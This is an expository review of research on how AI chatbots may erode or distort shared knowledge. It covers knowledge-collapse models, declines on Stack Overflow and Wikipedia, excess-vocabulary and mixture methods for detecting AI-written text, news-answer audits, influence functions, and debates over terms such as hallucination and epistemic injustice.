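Suppose two-thirds of people belong to a majority group, and everyone is ten times as likely to know any given member of their own group as any given member of the other. The paper's formulas give the majority 78% of the weight without AI, which is more than its fair 67%. Now suppose there is also an AI whose training represents both groups in exact proportion to their size. The minority relies on it for 90% of its opinion, and the majority for 1%. The majority's weight rises to 88% if the AI follows current opinion almost instantly, but falls to 69% if the AI moves only 1% of the way toward current opinion in each round.

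The fast AI does worse because it soon trains on the opinions of a minority that is mostly repeating the AI, while the slow one keeps an average from when the minority still had its own information. The result depends on how much each group relies on the AI. If both groups took 20% of their opinion from it, even the fast AI would bring the majority's weight down to 72%. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues prove that some choices of training weights improve on having no AI across the whole range of plausible societies when updating is slow enough, but essentially none do when it is too fast.

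Giving the minority extra weight in training can help when the groups are moderately segregated, but it can overcorrect when they mix freely and fail when they hardly mix.

The paper also compares one global AI with local ones, each trained on the group that has first-hand knowledge of its topic. The local AIs leave people better informed on every topic than they would be with no AI. Replacing them with a global AI makes people worse informed about at least one topic, because a single set of training weights can't favour the best-informed group on every topic. This result depends heavily on the assumption that designers know which group is well informed. For a famine, someone would have to decide whether the survivors or the ministry of agriculture knew more about it.

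### What the critics say

In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) raise the most damaging objection to the collapse model of Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar. They point out that the model's conclusions depend on the elasticity of effort, which Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar don't measure. Kallel and El Louadi expect it to vary widely, because liability, licensing and reputation give doctors, lawyers and engineers reasons to keep learning even when a machine answers well. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar also say that required years of medical training make effort less elastic. Their example of doctors therefore illustrates how the model works better than it shows where a collapse is likely. A website that depends on unpaid volunteers has much less protection against collapse.

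Kallel and El Louadi also object to the assumption that AI adds no general knowledge. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, has predicted protein structures that biologists everywhere can use. An AI assistant might also help a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report, so that less effort produces more public knowledge.

The working paper partly answers this objection. In one extension, AI also improves the pooling of human knowledge, and general knowledge still vanishes as accuracy increases unless the pooling improves fast enough. In another, AI produces a steady flow of general knowledge by itself, so the stock never reaches zero, though more accurate advice still reduces it. Because that flow is fixed regardless of the advice's accuracy, the paper doesn't rule out that general knowledge could grow with accuracy if AI systems that advise better also discover more. Acemoglu,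 Kong and Ozdaglar expect real discoveries mainly where a machine can check the result, as in games and formal proofs. A history of a famine can't be checked this way.

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins criticises the model for leaving out overlapping generations. Everyone in it is alike, lives for one period and learns only for private benefit. Drawing on anthropology, she compares senior experts to grandmothers, who help others' children survive long after their own childbearing years. She argues that senior experts similarly work to preserve knowledge, and that AI advice doesn't remove their reasons for doing so. Even a few such people would keep the stock of general knowledge above zero.

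That would rule out a complete collapse, but not a long decline to a low level. Senior experts became experts by working through cases when they were young. If AI takes over the work of beginners, there may be fewer such experts in thirty years. The working paper cites research by Ide (2025) on a closely related problem, in which firms that automate entry-level tasks disrupt how experts pass practical knowledge on to novices.

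People can also respond by going back to learning for themselves when AI fails them. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* reports on a simulation by Collins and colleagues of Rogers' paradox, the finding that easy copying need not make a population better off, because some people copy outdated answers. The paradox remained when the simulation included an AI to copy from, but disappeared when people whose copied answer had failed could learn the answer for themselves. This works only if people notice the failure, and people who read a history that omits a famine usually don't notice the omission.

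In *Discussion of "AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse" and the geopolitical backdrop*, Fetzer thinks the danger is greater than it is in the model. He argues that investors already pay for private predictions about people and underpay for checking and sharing knowledge. He offers no measurements, but his argument fits the incentives in advertising and licensing.

Few of these critics defend the accuracy cap. Kallel and El Louadi note that no company wants to make its own product worse, and that any company that did would lose customers to its rivals. International rules would need a definition of accuracy, which has many dimensions, and a way to verify it in every country. Kallel and El Louadi consider limits within single professions more realistic, since regulators already control how some professionals give advice, but they prefer better pooling of human knowledge to either kind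 of limit. Robbins objects that the cap is like spoiling children's food to make them forage, which is not how humans solved the problem of feeding them.

### What happened to Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

The best evidence that people contribute less comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. Anyone who later has the same problem can read the solution there, but if a programmer asks a chatbot instead, the conversation stays private.

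Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, studied the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. According to Kallel and El Louadi, the study found that the number of questions on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter relative to comparable platforms and to regions with restricted access to ChatGPT. The comparison helps rule out a general loss of interest in such websites, which would have affected the other platforms too, but it can't exclude a cause that affected only Stack Overflow in those months. Activity has continued to fall since, but this is weaker evidence because more and more other things have changed too.

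A fall in questions also doesn't necessarily mean that knowledge has been lost. Kallel and El Louadi point out that programmers may have moved their reasoning to private chats and company wikis. Some of it may also have reached later models as training data. In that case the knowledge still exists, but other programmers can't look it up. Researchers would need data from both private and public channels to tell these possibilities apart.

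Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar cite *Wikipedia contributions in the wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu et al., 2025) for the finding that people read and wrote fewer Wikipedia articles in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute. Comparing subjects helps to exclude causes that affect all of Wikipedia, such as a change in how search engines rank it. But the subjects that ChatGPT handles well may differ in other ways. For example, public interest in them may already have been fading. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar also co-wrote the Wikipedia study, so the theory and this piece of evidence aren't fully independent.

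Someone who gets Wikipedia's content through a chatbot may learn the same facts, so fewer readers don't necessarily mean less knowledge. The fall in writing matters more, because Wikipedia's articles need people to update them. The two declines may also be connected, because someone who never opens an article won't notice mistakes she could have corrected. The MIT Stone Center calls the evidence from both websites "suggestive".

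Other studies show that AI can help people do their jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), cited by Kallel and El Louadi, found that customer-support staff with an AI assistant resolved problems faster, and that the least experienced gained most. If workers spent the time they saved on harder problems and published what they learned, public knowledge could grow even as the number of simple questions on Stack Overflow fell. The studies measured individual productivity, so they don't show whether this happens.

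Companies introduce AI assistants at different times, and Kallel and El Louadi suggest using this to measure both how much each contributor shares and how many people stop contributing. They expect the number who stop to matter more for collapse. In their simplified version of the model, AI advice also gets worse in fields where people have stopped adding to public knowledge, because AI systems draw on that knowledge. None of the studies they review has observed such a decline. In the original model, the advice stays accurate but becomes useless because people no longer have the general knowledge they need to apply it.

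## How such distortions are detected and traced to a cause

Stack Overflow records the date of every question, so researchers could compare activity on the site before and after the release of ChatGPT. Most structural distortions are harder to observe. A single answer that omits a famine, for example, is almost no evidence of a wider pattern. Researchers also have hardly any unaffected group for comparison, because people who have never used a chatbot still read articles and worksheets that others wrote with one. Providers also replace models within months, often before anyone publishes a study of them.

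To detect these distortions, researchers have looked for traces of AI in published text, run experiments on people, and audited large samples of AI answers. Finding the cause of a distortion is even harder than detecting it, and AI providers hold much of the evidence.

### Counting the words that chatbots favour

Chatbots use some words, such as "delves" and "underscores", far more often than scientists used to. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, used this difference to estimate how many abstracts were written with the help of a language model. They took the idea from studies of excess mortality, which compare deaths during a pandemic with the number expected from earlier years.

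Suppose a word would normally appear in 2% of abstracts but now appears in 7%. At least 5% of abstracts then contain the word only because something changed how people write. If chatbots caused the change, they altered at least 5% of abstracts. The true share is probably higher, because a chatbot doesn't put the word into every abstract it edits.

Kobak and colleagues analysed 15.1 million English abstracts of biomedical papers from 2010 to 2024. They extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict how often each word would have appeared in 2024 without chatbots. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as predicted, and the share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than predicted. To raise their minimum estimate of how many abstracts had gone through a language model, they then counted abstracts that contained at least one word from a list. The share of these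 abstracts exceeded the prediction by 13.6 percentage points for a list of 291 rare words, and by 13.4 points for a separate list of ten common ones, including "crucial" and "notably". They estimated that at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024 had gone through a language model.

Other events change vocabulary too. The COVID pandemic produced up to 190 excess words in a year, compared with 454 in 2024. But nearly all the pandemic words named a subject, such as "remdesivir". The 2024 words were almost all stylistic, such as "notably", and a new research topic wouldn't explain their spread across fields.

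The simple gap greatly understates AI use when the words are common. Suppose that 80 of every 100 papers would contain a word from some long list anyway, and that 98 now do. The gap is only 18 points, but only 20 papers had room to change, and 18 of them did. If chatbot users are otherwise typical authors, at least 18/20, or 90%, of all papers have gone through a chatbot. In general,

share altered ≥ (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

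For the word that rose from 2% to 7%, this gives 5.1%, so the correction hardly matters for rare words.

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, applied this formula to the full texts of about 1.2 million papers. For December 2025, they estimated that 68% of abstracts showed signs of AI-assisted writing, and that 89% of papers showed them in at least one main section. In passages of equal length, the share was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections.

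The 89% figure may be somewhat too high, because chatbot users are probably not typical. Before 2023, the marker words were much rarer in papers from countries where most people aren't native English speakers. Researchers in those countries now appear to use chatbots more (72% of papers in 2025, against 37% elsewhere). The formula gives extra weight to papers that would otherwise have lacked the words, and so to the heaviest users. Still, the estimate is plausible. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, cited by Holzwarth and colleagues, over 70% of researchers said they used language models for help with writing.

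Every such estimate also becomes less reliable with time since 2022. Some people pick up chatbot words from their reading, while others avoid them for fear of looking lazy. In *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, Thelwall and Kousha (2026) tracked 80 suspect terms in 1.25 million articles and found that some had declined between 2024 and 2025 while others kept increasing. A researcher using an old word list could mistake a change in word choice for a fall in AI use.

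Punctuation can also be a marker. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) reports that, after four stable years, the share of press releases from members of the US Congress with at least one unspaced em dash in their prose rose from about 13% to 24.8% in 2025. Among 262 offices with enough releases in both periods, about three-quarters used the dash more, so the rise did not come only from new offices with different habits.

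### Estimating the share of AI text in a mixture

The excess-vocabulary method needs no sample of AI writing, but *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) used one to estimate how much of the text in peer reviews at AI conferences came from chatbots. The researchers collected reviews from before ChatGPT, then had a language model write reviews under the same instructions. They counted how often each adjective appeared in the human sentences and in the AI ones.

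They then treated the new reviews as a mixture,

(1 − α) × human writing + α × AI writing,

and looked for the α that made the observed adjectives most probable. With a single adjective, the calculation is simple. If it appears in 1% of human sentences, 11% of AI sentences and 2% of the new ones, then α is 10%, because the new figure is a tenth of the way from 1% to 11%. Using all the adjectives together makes the estimate much steadier. Liang and colleagues tested the method on mixtures whose true α they knew.

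"Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale" estimated that chatbots had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in peer reviews, depending on the conference. The share was higher in reviews submitted in the last three days before a deadline. The paper found no significant sign of AI use in reviews for the Nature journals.

*Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to 1.1 million papers and preprints. By September 2024, its estimate of language model use had reached 22.5% of sentences in computer science abstracts and 7.7% in mathematics. But the method also gave 2.4% and 2.5% for November 2022, and ChatGPT came out on the last day of that month, so two or three points of any such estimate are probably false alarms.

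Estimates of this kind vary a lot, partly because they count different things. A paper with one reworked paragraph counts fully towards the 89% of Holzwarth and colleagues but adds only a few sentences to a mixture estimate. Estimates also depend on the choice of AI sample. Holzwarth and colleagues cite two studies of the same computer science abstracts that estimated 18% and 35% because they used different models and prompts. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) reports 26.9% of abstracts for 2025 based on excess vocabulary, and 18.8% based on a stricter procedure that classified individual abstracts.

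The sample of human writing can also mislead if writers in a country or field have always favored words that are common in chatbot output. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) tests for this by comparing a common human baseline with separate baselines for each country and field. It also applies the method to publications from 2021, where any AI use it detects must be a false alarm.

Both methods detect the use of AI, not distortion. The estimates of AI use rise when a scientist has a chatbot polish a sound abstract. They don't rise when the teacher reads a chatbot's history of the country and writes the worksheet in her own words, even though the worksheet still leaves out the famine.

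Liang and colleagues came a little closer to measuring a loss of variety. They estimated that AI had changed 23.0% of sentences in computer science abstracts that closely resembled another abstract, and 18.7% in more distinctive ones. Chatbots may make papers more alike, but researchers in crowded fields may also use chatbots more because they are in a hurry. The fields of heavy and light users looked about equally crowded in 2022, which weakly favours the first explanation.

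### What changes when a chatbot edits a text

A better way to find distortion is to give people and models the same text to revise. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 students wrote essays for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their drafts. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to three recent models. The students' revisions show how the drafts would have been revised without AI, a comparison that most other studies lack.

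The students made small changes that took their essays in different directions, while all three models made larger changes that moved the essays in a common direction, even when told only to correct the grammar. One student had written that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku's grammar edit removed the "perhaps" and added a condition about implementing the cars efficiently.

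Abdulhai and colleagues measured the changes with similarity scores like those in *Artificial Hivemind*, and these scores partly reflect wording. But removing the "perhaps" changes the content, and few people would check for that after asking for a grammar correction.

Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them a chatbot to use as they liked. People who used it extensively were nearly 70% more likely to write an essay that took neither side. The chatbot may not have caused all of this difference, because participants chose how much to use it, and someone with no strong opinion about money may be more willing to let a chatbot write the essay. Comparing all 55 with the 45 who had no chatbot would avoid this problem, but it would dilute the effect, because 28 of the 55 used the chatbot little or not at all for writing text.

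### Whether the changes affect people's choices and opinions

A slanted text does little harm if readers ignore it. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes a study in which Abeer Alessa and colleagues had models summarise product reviews. In 26.5% of cases, the summary differed in sentiment from the review. The researchers then had 70 people read either original reviews or summaries. They found that 84% of those who read summaries said they would buy the product, compared with 52% of those who read the originals.

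The university says this made customers "32% more likely" to buy. The difference is 32 percentage points, which makes them about 62% more likely. But the researchers picked summaries with extreme changes, for example from negative to positive, so the result doesn't apply to the average summary. If every summary that changed the sentiment had raised purchases by 32 points and the rest had no effect, the average rise would be about 8.5 points. Even that is probably too high, since most of the changes were presumably less extreme. The models were also small or old (the only closed one was GPT-3.5-turbo), and participants only said whether they would buy a headset, without spending any money.

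Opinions can shift in a similar way. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant configured to favour one side. Their posts leaned towards the assistant's side, and so did the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

Because the researchers assigned the assistants at random, the participants' earlier opinions can't explain the result. The experiment shows that a slant can pass from an assistant to its user, but the researchers introduced the slant on purpose and measured opinions right after the writing task. Abdulhai and colleagues show that ordinary assistants also slant what people write. Nobody has yet followed people who use an ordinary assistant for a year to check whether their opinions drift in the direction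 of its edits.

A block or an outage can create a natural experiment by taking a chatbot away from some people but not others. OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in April 2023 after the country's data protection authority objected to how it handled personal data. Economists used the ban to compare the output of programmers in Italy with that of programmers elsewhere in Europe.

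Such an event is much less useful for detecting distortions of knowledge. People could get around the Italian block with software that hides their location. More importantly, what people know narrows over years, and four weeks without a chatbot wouldn't teach anyone about a famine they had never heard of. A lasting difference in access between regions would be a better test, provided the regions didn't differ in other ways that affect what people read.

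### Auditing answers about the news

Auditors can also collect many AI answers and have experts grade them, rather than look for effects on people. The largest such study of news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded over 3,000 answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

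The study's best-known result, given in the headline of beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content*, is that 45% of answers had at least one significant problem. But many of these problems concerned source credit. According to the press release, which Library Learning Space also reproduces, 31% of answers had serious problems with sources, such as missing or misleading credits, and 20% had major problems with accuracy, such as outdated information or invented details. An accurate answer that didn't link to its source could therefore count towards the 45%, and "misrepresent" is too strong a word for that omission.

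Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. The other three assistants averaged about 35%, assuming each of the four supplied a quarter of the answers. Such a large gap, mostly in sourcing, suggests a fault in how Google's product finds and displays sources. The remaining problems occurred in every language and product, which better fits a structural cause.

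The audit was a wider repeat of one the BBC published in February 2025. The BBC's results improved a little by the second round, but error rates remained high. The EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. This would help because each round covers only the products available at the time.

The journalists who graded the answers worked for broadcasters that want more control over how AI companies use their journalism, so they had a reason to be strict. A bigger weakness is that they weren't given comparable short answers written by people, so the study can't be used to estimate how often a busy human researcher would have made the same mistakes. A count of faulty answers also doesn't measure slant, because it leaves out the direction of the errors.

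### Comparing stages, products and providers

An audit can show that answers lean one way, but not why. To find the cause, researchers compare systems that differ in as few ways as possible.

| Comparison | What differs | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| A base model and its released version | All training after pretraining | Whether raters, guidelines or the training method caused the change |
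| The same model with and without the chatbot product around it | Hidden instructions, filters and retrieval | Which setting matters, and whether the model really is the same |
| The same model in two languages | The text available in each language | Whether later training also differed between languages |
| Models from different providers | Almost everything | Which of the many differences matters |

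Peter and colleagues compared base models with their released versions to find which climate solutions became rarer. If a base model mentions the famine in 20% of its histories and the released model in 10%, a researcher needs only about 200 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of significance. The obstacle is that the companies behind the most popular chatbots don't offer the public their base models. A few open projects, such as Olmo from the Allen Institute for AI, also publish the training text and intermediate versions, so researchers can examine one training step at a time. Results from these models may not carry over to ChatGPT, which was trained with different data and raters.

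Researchers can study the effect of the product around a model by comparing the chatbot's web interface with the API, the direct connection that programmers use. The API usually bypasses the consumer chatbot's hidden instructions, so if a model rates pseudo-science as more credible on the website than through the API, the product settings are the likely cause. Scarso and colleagues queried four model families both ways at four points between October 2025 and February 2026. The models' positions on contested claims were not stable over those months, so such a finding can quickly become outdated.

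Comparisons between providers are the easiest to run, but their results are the hardest to interpret. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (2026), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked models to describe political figures and examined how favourable the descriptions were. Vidotto cites their finding that these evaluations differ systematically between models from different geopolitical regions, and a similar finding by Noels and colleagues about which subjects models avoid.

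These differences are real, but the comparison does not fully support the explanation in the title of the paper by Buyl and colleagues. A Chinese model and an American one differ in their training text, raters and filters, and in the laws their providers obey. The creators' ideology may have influenced all of these or only some. A difference between languages within one model is more informative because the provider stays the same, which is why Western models' silence in Simplified Chinese points so clearly to censored text.

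Even a researcher with full access to every stage couldn't say what percentage of a distortion each stage caused. In the famine example, the short default length halves the share of histories that mention the famine. If a provider lifted that limit first, the share would rise from 5% to 10%. If it had already repaired the text collection and the raters' judgments, lifting the limit would raise the share from 30% to 60%. The limit's apparent contribution is therefore five points or thirty, depending on what else the provider has fixed. Two companies could each honestly claim that their own stage made only a small difference.

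### Linking an answer to its training text

When pretraining seems to be the cause, researchers want to know which documents were responsible. The most direct test is to remove a document, retrain the model and see what changes. Retraining a large model even once costs too much, let alone once for each of billions of documents.

Influence functions approximate the result without retraining. They estimate how much more probable an answer would become if one document counted slightly more in training:

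influence ≈ gₐᵀ H⁻¹ g_d.

Here g_d is the change to the model's internal settings that would most increase the probability of the document, and gₐ is the corresponding change for the answer. H describes how much each change would worsen the model's predictions of the rest of the training text. If the two changes point in similar directions after accounting for H, the document supports the answer. Grosse and colleagues applied a version of this method to models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). The approximation is rough for large neural networks, and it requires access to the model's internals and training text.

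Searching the training text for passages that match the answer word for word takes less computation. OLMoTrace, a tool for the Olmo models, does this within seconds. But a match doesn't show that the passage caused the answer, since the model might have produced the same sentence without it. The search can also miss documents that influenced the answer but share no phrase with it.

Both methods work best when an answer depends on a few documents, as an obscure date might, but structural distortions usually depend on a great many. Suppose the text collection contains 1,000 accounts of the country, of which 200 mention the famine. Deleting one of the other 800 would raise the share that mention it from 20% to 20.02%. To reach the historians' 60%, an engineer would have to delete 667 accounts that contain no mistakes.

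Omissions are harder to trace because the most important documents may be ones nobody collected. Researchers can calculate the probability a model gives to a missing sentence, such as "a famine killed a tenth of the population", and find out which documents in its training data raise or lower it. But they can't calculate the influence of testimony that is still in an archive. They could scan the testimony, add it to the training data and retrain a small model to see whether it mentions the famine. This would be a proper experiment, though a larger model might respond differently.

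### Sorting one answer into Vidotto's four classes

Vidotto proposes that auditors distinguish factual error, systematic omission, corpus bias (bias in the training text), and distortion from prompts or post-training (all training after pretraining, including preference training). The purpose is to identify the mechanism behind a distortion without guessing at anyone's intentions.

Suppose a chatbot gives this answer about the country with the famine: "The land reform of 1933 broke up the old estates. After some difficult years, the country built a modern steel industry." The reform actually began in 1931.

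| Class | What it would explain in this answer | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | The date 1933 | Compare the sentence with the record |
| Systematic omission | The missing famine | Compare many answers with many histories by historians |
| Corpus bias | The missing famine, if few accounts in the training text mention it | Count the accounts, or question the base model |
| Distortion from post-training or prompts | The missing famine or the mild "difficult years", if raters or settings favoured them | Compare the base and released models, then vary the wording and settings |

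The missing famine appears in three rows because some classes (error and omission) describe what is wrong with an answer, while others (corpus bias and post-training) describe where the fault came from. An auditor would do better to record both, for example "omission, mostly from the corpus". The wrong date needs a cause too. The training text may have contained a mistake, or the model may have guessed because the text gave the right date only once.

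Auditors can reliably distinguish factual errors from the other classes, often from a single answer. They can also identify systematic omissions if they have enough answers and a fair baseline, but historians may disagree about the baseline, such as whether a short history should mention the famine. Outsiders can separate corpus bias from the effects of post-training in open models, but not in most commercial ones. Vidotto conceded in a January 2026 draft that his analysis did not distinguish a base model's biases from those that later training adds, although two of his classes depend on that distinction.

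The draft also lists measures that any outsider could use. They include the share of claims with checkable references, how often a model expresses doubt, the range of countries and languages among its sources, and whether its answers stay the same when a user rewords the question or asks a follow-up. These measures help spot unreliable answers, but some would not detect the omission of the famine, since a model that left it out under every wording would get a perfect score for stability.

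An auditor learns more from follow-up questions that ask about the missing item directly. If the chatbot replies to "Was there a famine in the 1930s?" with an accurate account, the information is somewhere in the system, and the problem is how rarely the chatbot mentions it unprompted. The training corpus may still be the cause. A model trained on text in which one account in five mentions the famine could answer the direct question accurately but would still leave the famine out of most short histories.

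With a closed model, an outsider can go a little further by rewording the question, using the API and switching off retrieval where the provider allows it. If the famine is still missing, the prompt and the product settings are probably not the main cause. The cause could still be the text collection or the later training, and only someone with the base model or the training records can find out which.

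## What the effects are called, and what each name implies

The word an auditor uses to report the missing famine affects what other people do about it. If she calls it a hallucination, engineers will look for a fault in the model, whereas calling it pollution may lead officials to consider limits on what companies can release.

### Six names and the remedies they suggest

Around 2000, computer-vision researchers used "hallucination" approvingly for software that added plausible detail to blurred faces. For language models, the word now means a plausible falsehood. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) treats hallucinations as a distinct kind of misinformation because they come from systems with no beliefs and no intention to deceive. It argues that fact-checking and similar remedies assume a human source with an agenda.

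Shao's opening example shows how the word "hallucination" can mislead. In February 2025, Google's AI Overviews presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers. Someone who hallucinates perceives a thing that isn't there, but a person had written this story as a joke. The error also needs a different fix from inventing birthdays, which a model should avoid by abstaining more often, because a search product that repeats satire needs to judge its sources better. Finally, the word makes an error sound like an illness, which draws attention away from the people who rewarded the model for guessing.

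"Confabulation" comes from neurology, where it describes patients filling gaps in their memory with false recollections, without meaning to deceive anyone. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology uses it in its 2024 guidance on generative AI. The term fits the invented birthday better, since the model lacks a fact and makes one up. But it suggests that a better memory would solve the problem, and leaves out that models are also rewarded for guessing.

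Some philosophers reject both words and call the output "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech without concern for the truth. A liar, unlike a bullshitter, has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. On this view, developers design models to produce convincing text, so a model's true statements are bullshit as much as its false ones. The word puts pressure on companies that sell such text as information. But because it applies to all of a model's output, it can't explain why 95% of the histories omit the famine rather than, say, the steel industry. It also leaves out the training that does reward correct answers.

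"Slop", which the programmer Simon Willison helped to popularise in 2024, means low-quality AI content that people publish in bulk. The name implies that the blame lies with the people who publish it and the platforms that carry it. A polished, accurate history of the country wouldn't count as slop, even if it left out the famine.

The name "epistemic pollution" shifts attention from single texts to the surroundings in which people form beliefs. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024), citing Ryan (2018), says that unjust treatment of some groups' knowledge can "pollute the epistemic environment" for everyone. The comparison suits harms with many small contributors, such as the 20 clinics whose accurate pages crowded out the advice to wait. It suits the famine less well, because the histories lack something, whereas pollution adds something harmful. Exhausted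 soil would be a closer comparison for that case.

The newest of the six names is "epistemia". Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, define it as a condition in which plausible language takes the place of evaluating evidence. A student who asks a chatbot gets a finished conclusion and feels that she knows the subject, although she hasn't compared sources or weighed doubts. Quattrociocchi and colleagues distinguish epistemia from automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice too much, because they think a model has no beliefs that could deserve trust. Epistemia also doesn't depend on the error rate, since the student would be just as passive if the chatbot's history included the famine as if it omitted it.

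The weak point in Quattrociocchi and colleagues' argument is the claim that models can't suspend judgment and "must always produce an output", which they say makes hallucinations unavoidable. But GPT-5-mini declined to answer more than half of the questions in SimpleQA. They could reply that "I don't know" is also an output, and that the model produces it only because it is likely. But then having to produce an output doesn't make hallucinations unavoidable.

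| Name | Origin | What it picks out | What it leaves out | Who or what seems at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Computer vision, then language research | A plausible false statement | Omissions, and rewards for guessing | A malfunctioning model |
| Confabulation | Neurology | A false statement that fills a gap | Omissions, and rewards for guessing | The model's missing knowledge |
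| Bullshit | Philosophers, after Harry Frankfurt | All text produced without concern for truth | The direction in which answers lean | Companies that sell it as information |
| Slop | Online usage | Poor content in bulk | Polished, accurate answers | Publishers and platforms |
| Epistemic pollution | Ryan, then Kay and colleagues | Damage to shared sources of belief | Things that were never there | Many contributors together |
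| Epistemia | Quattrociocchi and colleagues | Fluent answers in place of evaluation | Which facts are missing, and who profits | The design of models, and institutions that rely on them |

"Careless speech" implies that somebody had a duty to take care, while "knowledge collapse" describes an outcome without identifying who is responsible.

### When people lack the words for a wrong

In her 2007 work on epistemic injustice, which wrongs people as knowers, the philosopher Miranda Fricker explained how a missing word can do harm. One form of epistemic injustice is testimonial injustice, where listeners disbelieve someone out of prejudice. Kay and colleagues give the example of Flint, Michigan, where officials repeatedly dismissed residents' complaints about foul-smelling tap water that turned out to contain high levels of lead.

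The other form, hermeneutical injustice, occurs when people can't make sense of an important part of their experience, or can't explain it to others, because the shared vocabulary has no concept for it. The gap exists because their group had little say in forming that vocabulary. Before the concept of sexual harassment existed, a woman whose boss kept touching her could describe each act, but even if everyone believed her, she had no word that marked the acts together as a serious wrong.

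Kay and colleagues extend both forms to generative AI. A model can amplify prejudices in its training text, and people can use one to fabricate material that discredits a group. A model can also lack the concepts it needs to represent a group's experience, which they call generative hermeneutical ignorance. It can also give people worse information because of who they are, which they call access injustice. Their evidence for access injustice includes a 2023 study in which Kazenwadel and Steinert asked GPT-3.5 about deaths in particular airstrikes. The model reported more deaths from Israeli airstrikes when asked in Arabic than when asked in Hebrew.

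This is a serious distortion, but calling it hermeneutical stretches Fricker's idea. A Hebrew speaker who gets the lower number has a word for airstrikes and only needs the right figure. Readers of the histories likewise know what a famine is. Supplying a missing concept is harder than correcting a figure, because people have to adopt the concept before they can use it.

Mollema (2025), in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, gives an example in which a model leaves out a culture's concepts. The Akan people, who live mainly in Ghana, use the word "okra" for what gives life to the body and "sunsum" for what drives a person. In July 2025, Mollema asked ChatGPT questions such as "What gives life to the body?", and none of its answers mentioned the Akan concepts. He accepts that a model can define okra on request, but objects that models don't use such concepts by default.

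Mollema calls the danger "generative hermeneutical erasure". Models push concepts from non-Western cultures to the statistical margins, and as more people learn from models, those concepts fall out of use. He argues that the ideas at risk are those that only one culture has, since ideas common to many cultures appear often enough to be safe. This is his reply to the objection that cultures have so much in common that the training text already covers much of everyone's life.

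His four questions show how ChatGPT answers by default, but they don't show erasure. If asked in English what gives life to the body, a Ghanaian doctor might also talk about oxygen. A better test would be to ask the questions in Twi, a major Akan language, and compare the answers with what Twi speakers say. Mollema also calls it erasure when DeepSeek refuses to say who the Chinese dissident artist Ai Weiwei is. That looks like censorship, which a company could end by removing a filter, but removing a filter wouldn't fix a shortage of Akan text. Using the same name for both problems therefore does little to show what needs repair.

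Miragoli is more specific about the mechanism, which he calls epistemic conformism. It is the tendency to treat information as relevant only if, and because, it is statistically dominant. Conformism isn't always bad, since the minority views it screens out could belong to neo-Nazis as easily as to climate scientists. It becomes unjust when some groups wrote most of the training text. According to figures Miragoli cites, 67% of American Reddit users in 2016 were men, and women and girls make up at most 15% of Wikipedia's contributors. On this account, okra is disadvantaged twice, because few Akan people wrote the training text and because the model favours whatever is common in it.

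Miragoli also argues that a system can wrong people by obstructing their search, regardless of what they would have found. His example is a girl who looks online for help in understanding her feelings for other girls and keeps getting sexualised pages written from a heterosexual point of view. He calls this zetetic injustice, from the Greek for seeking. The term fits her case better than that of most readers of the histories, who aren't looking for a famine and so meet no obstacle.

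### What incident registers can record

Names also determine what officials count. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly rich countries, has worked on common definitions for registers of AI incidents. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of AI directly or indirectly leads to harm. This includes harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD uses the term "hazard" when such harm is plausible but hasn't happened.

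This wording doesn't exclude slow effects. The omission of the famine from most answers could count as a "circumstance" that harms the community of survivors' descendants. The OECD also accepts that some harms affect whole societies and are hard to quantify.

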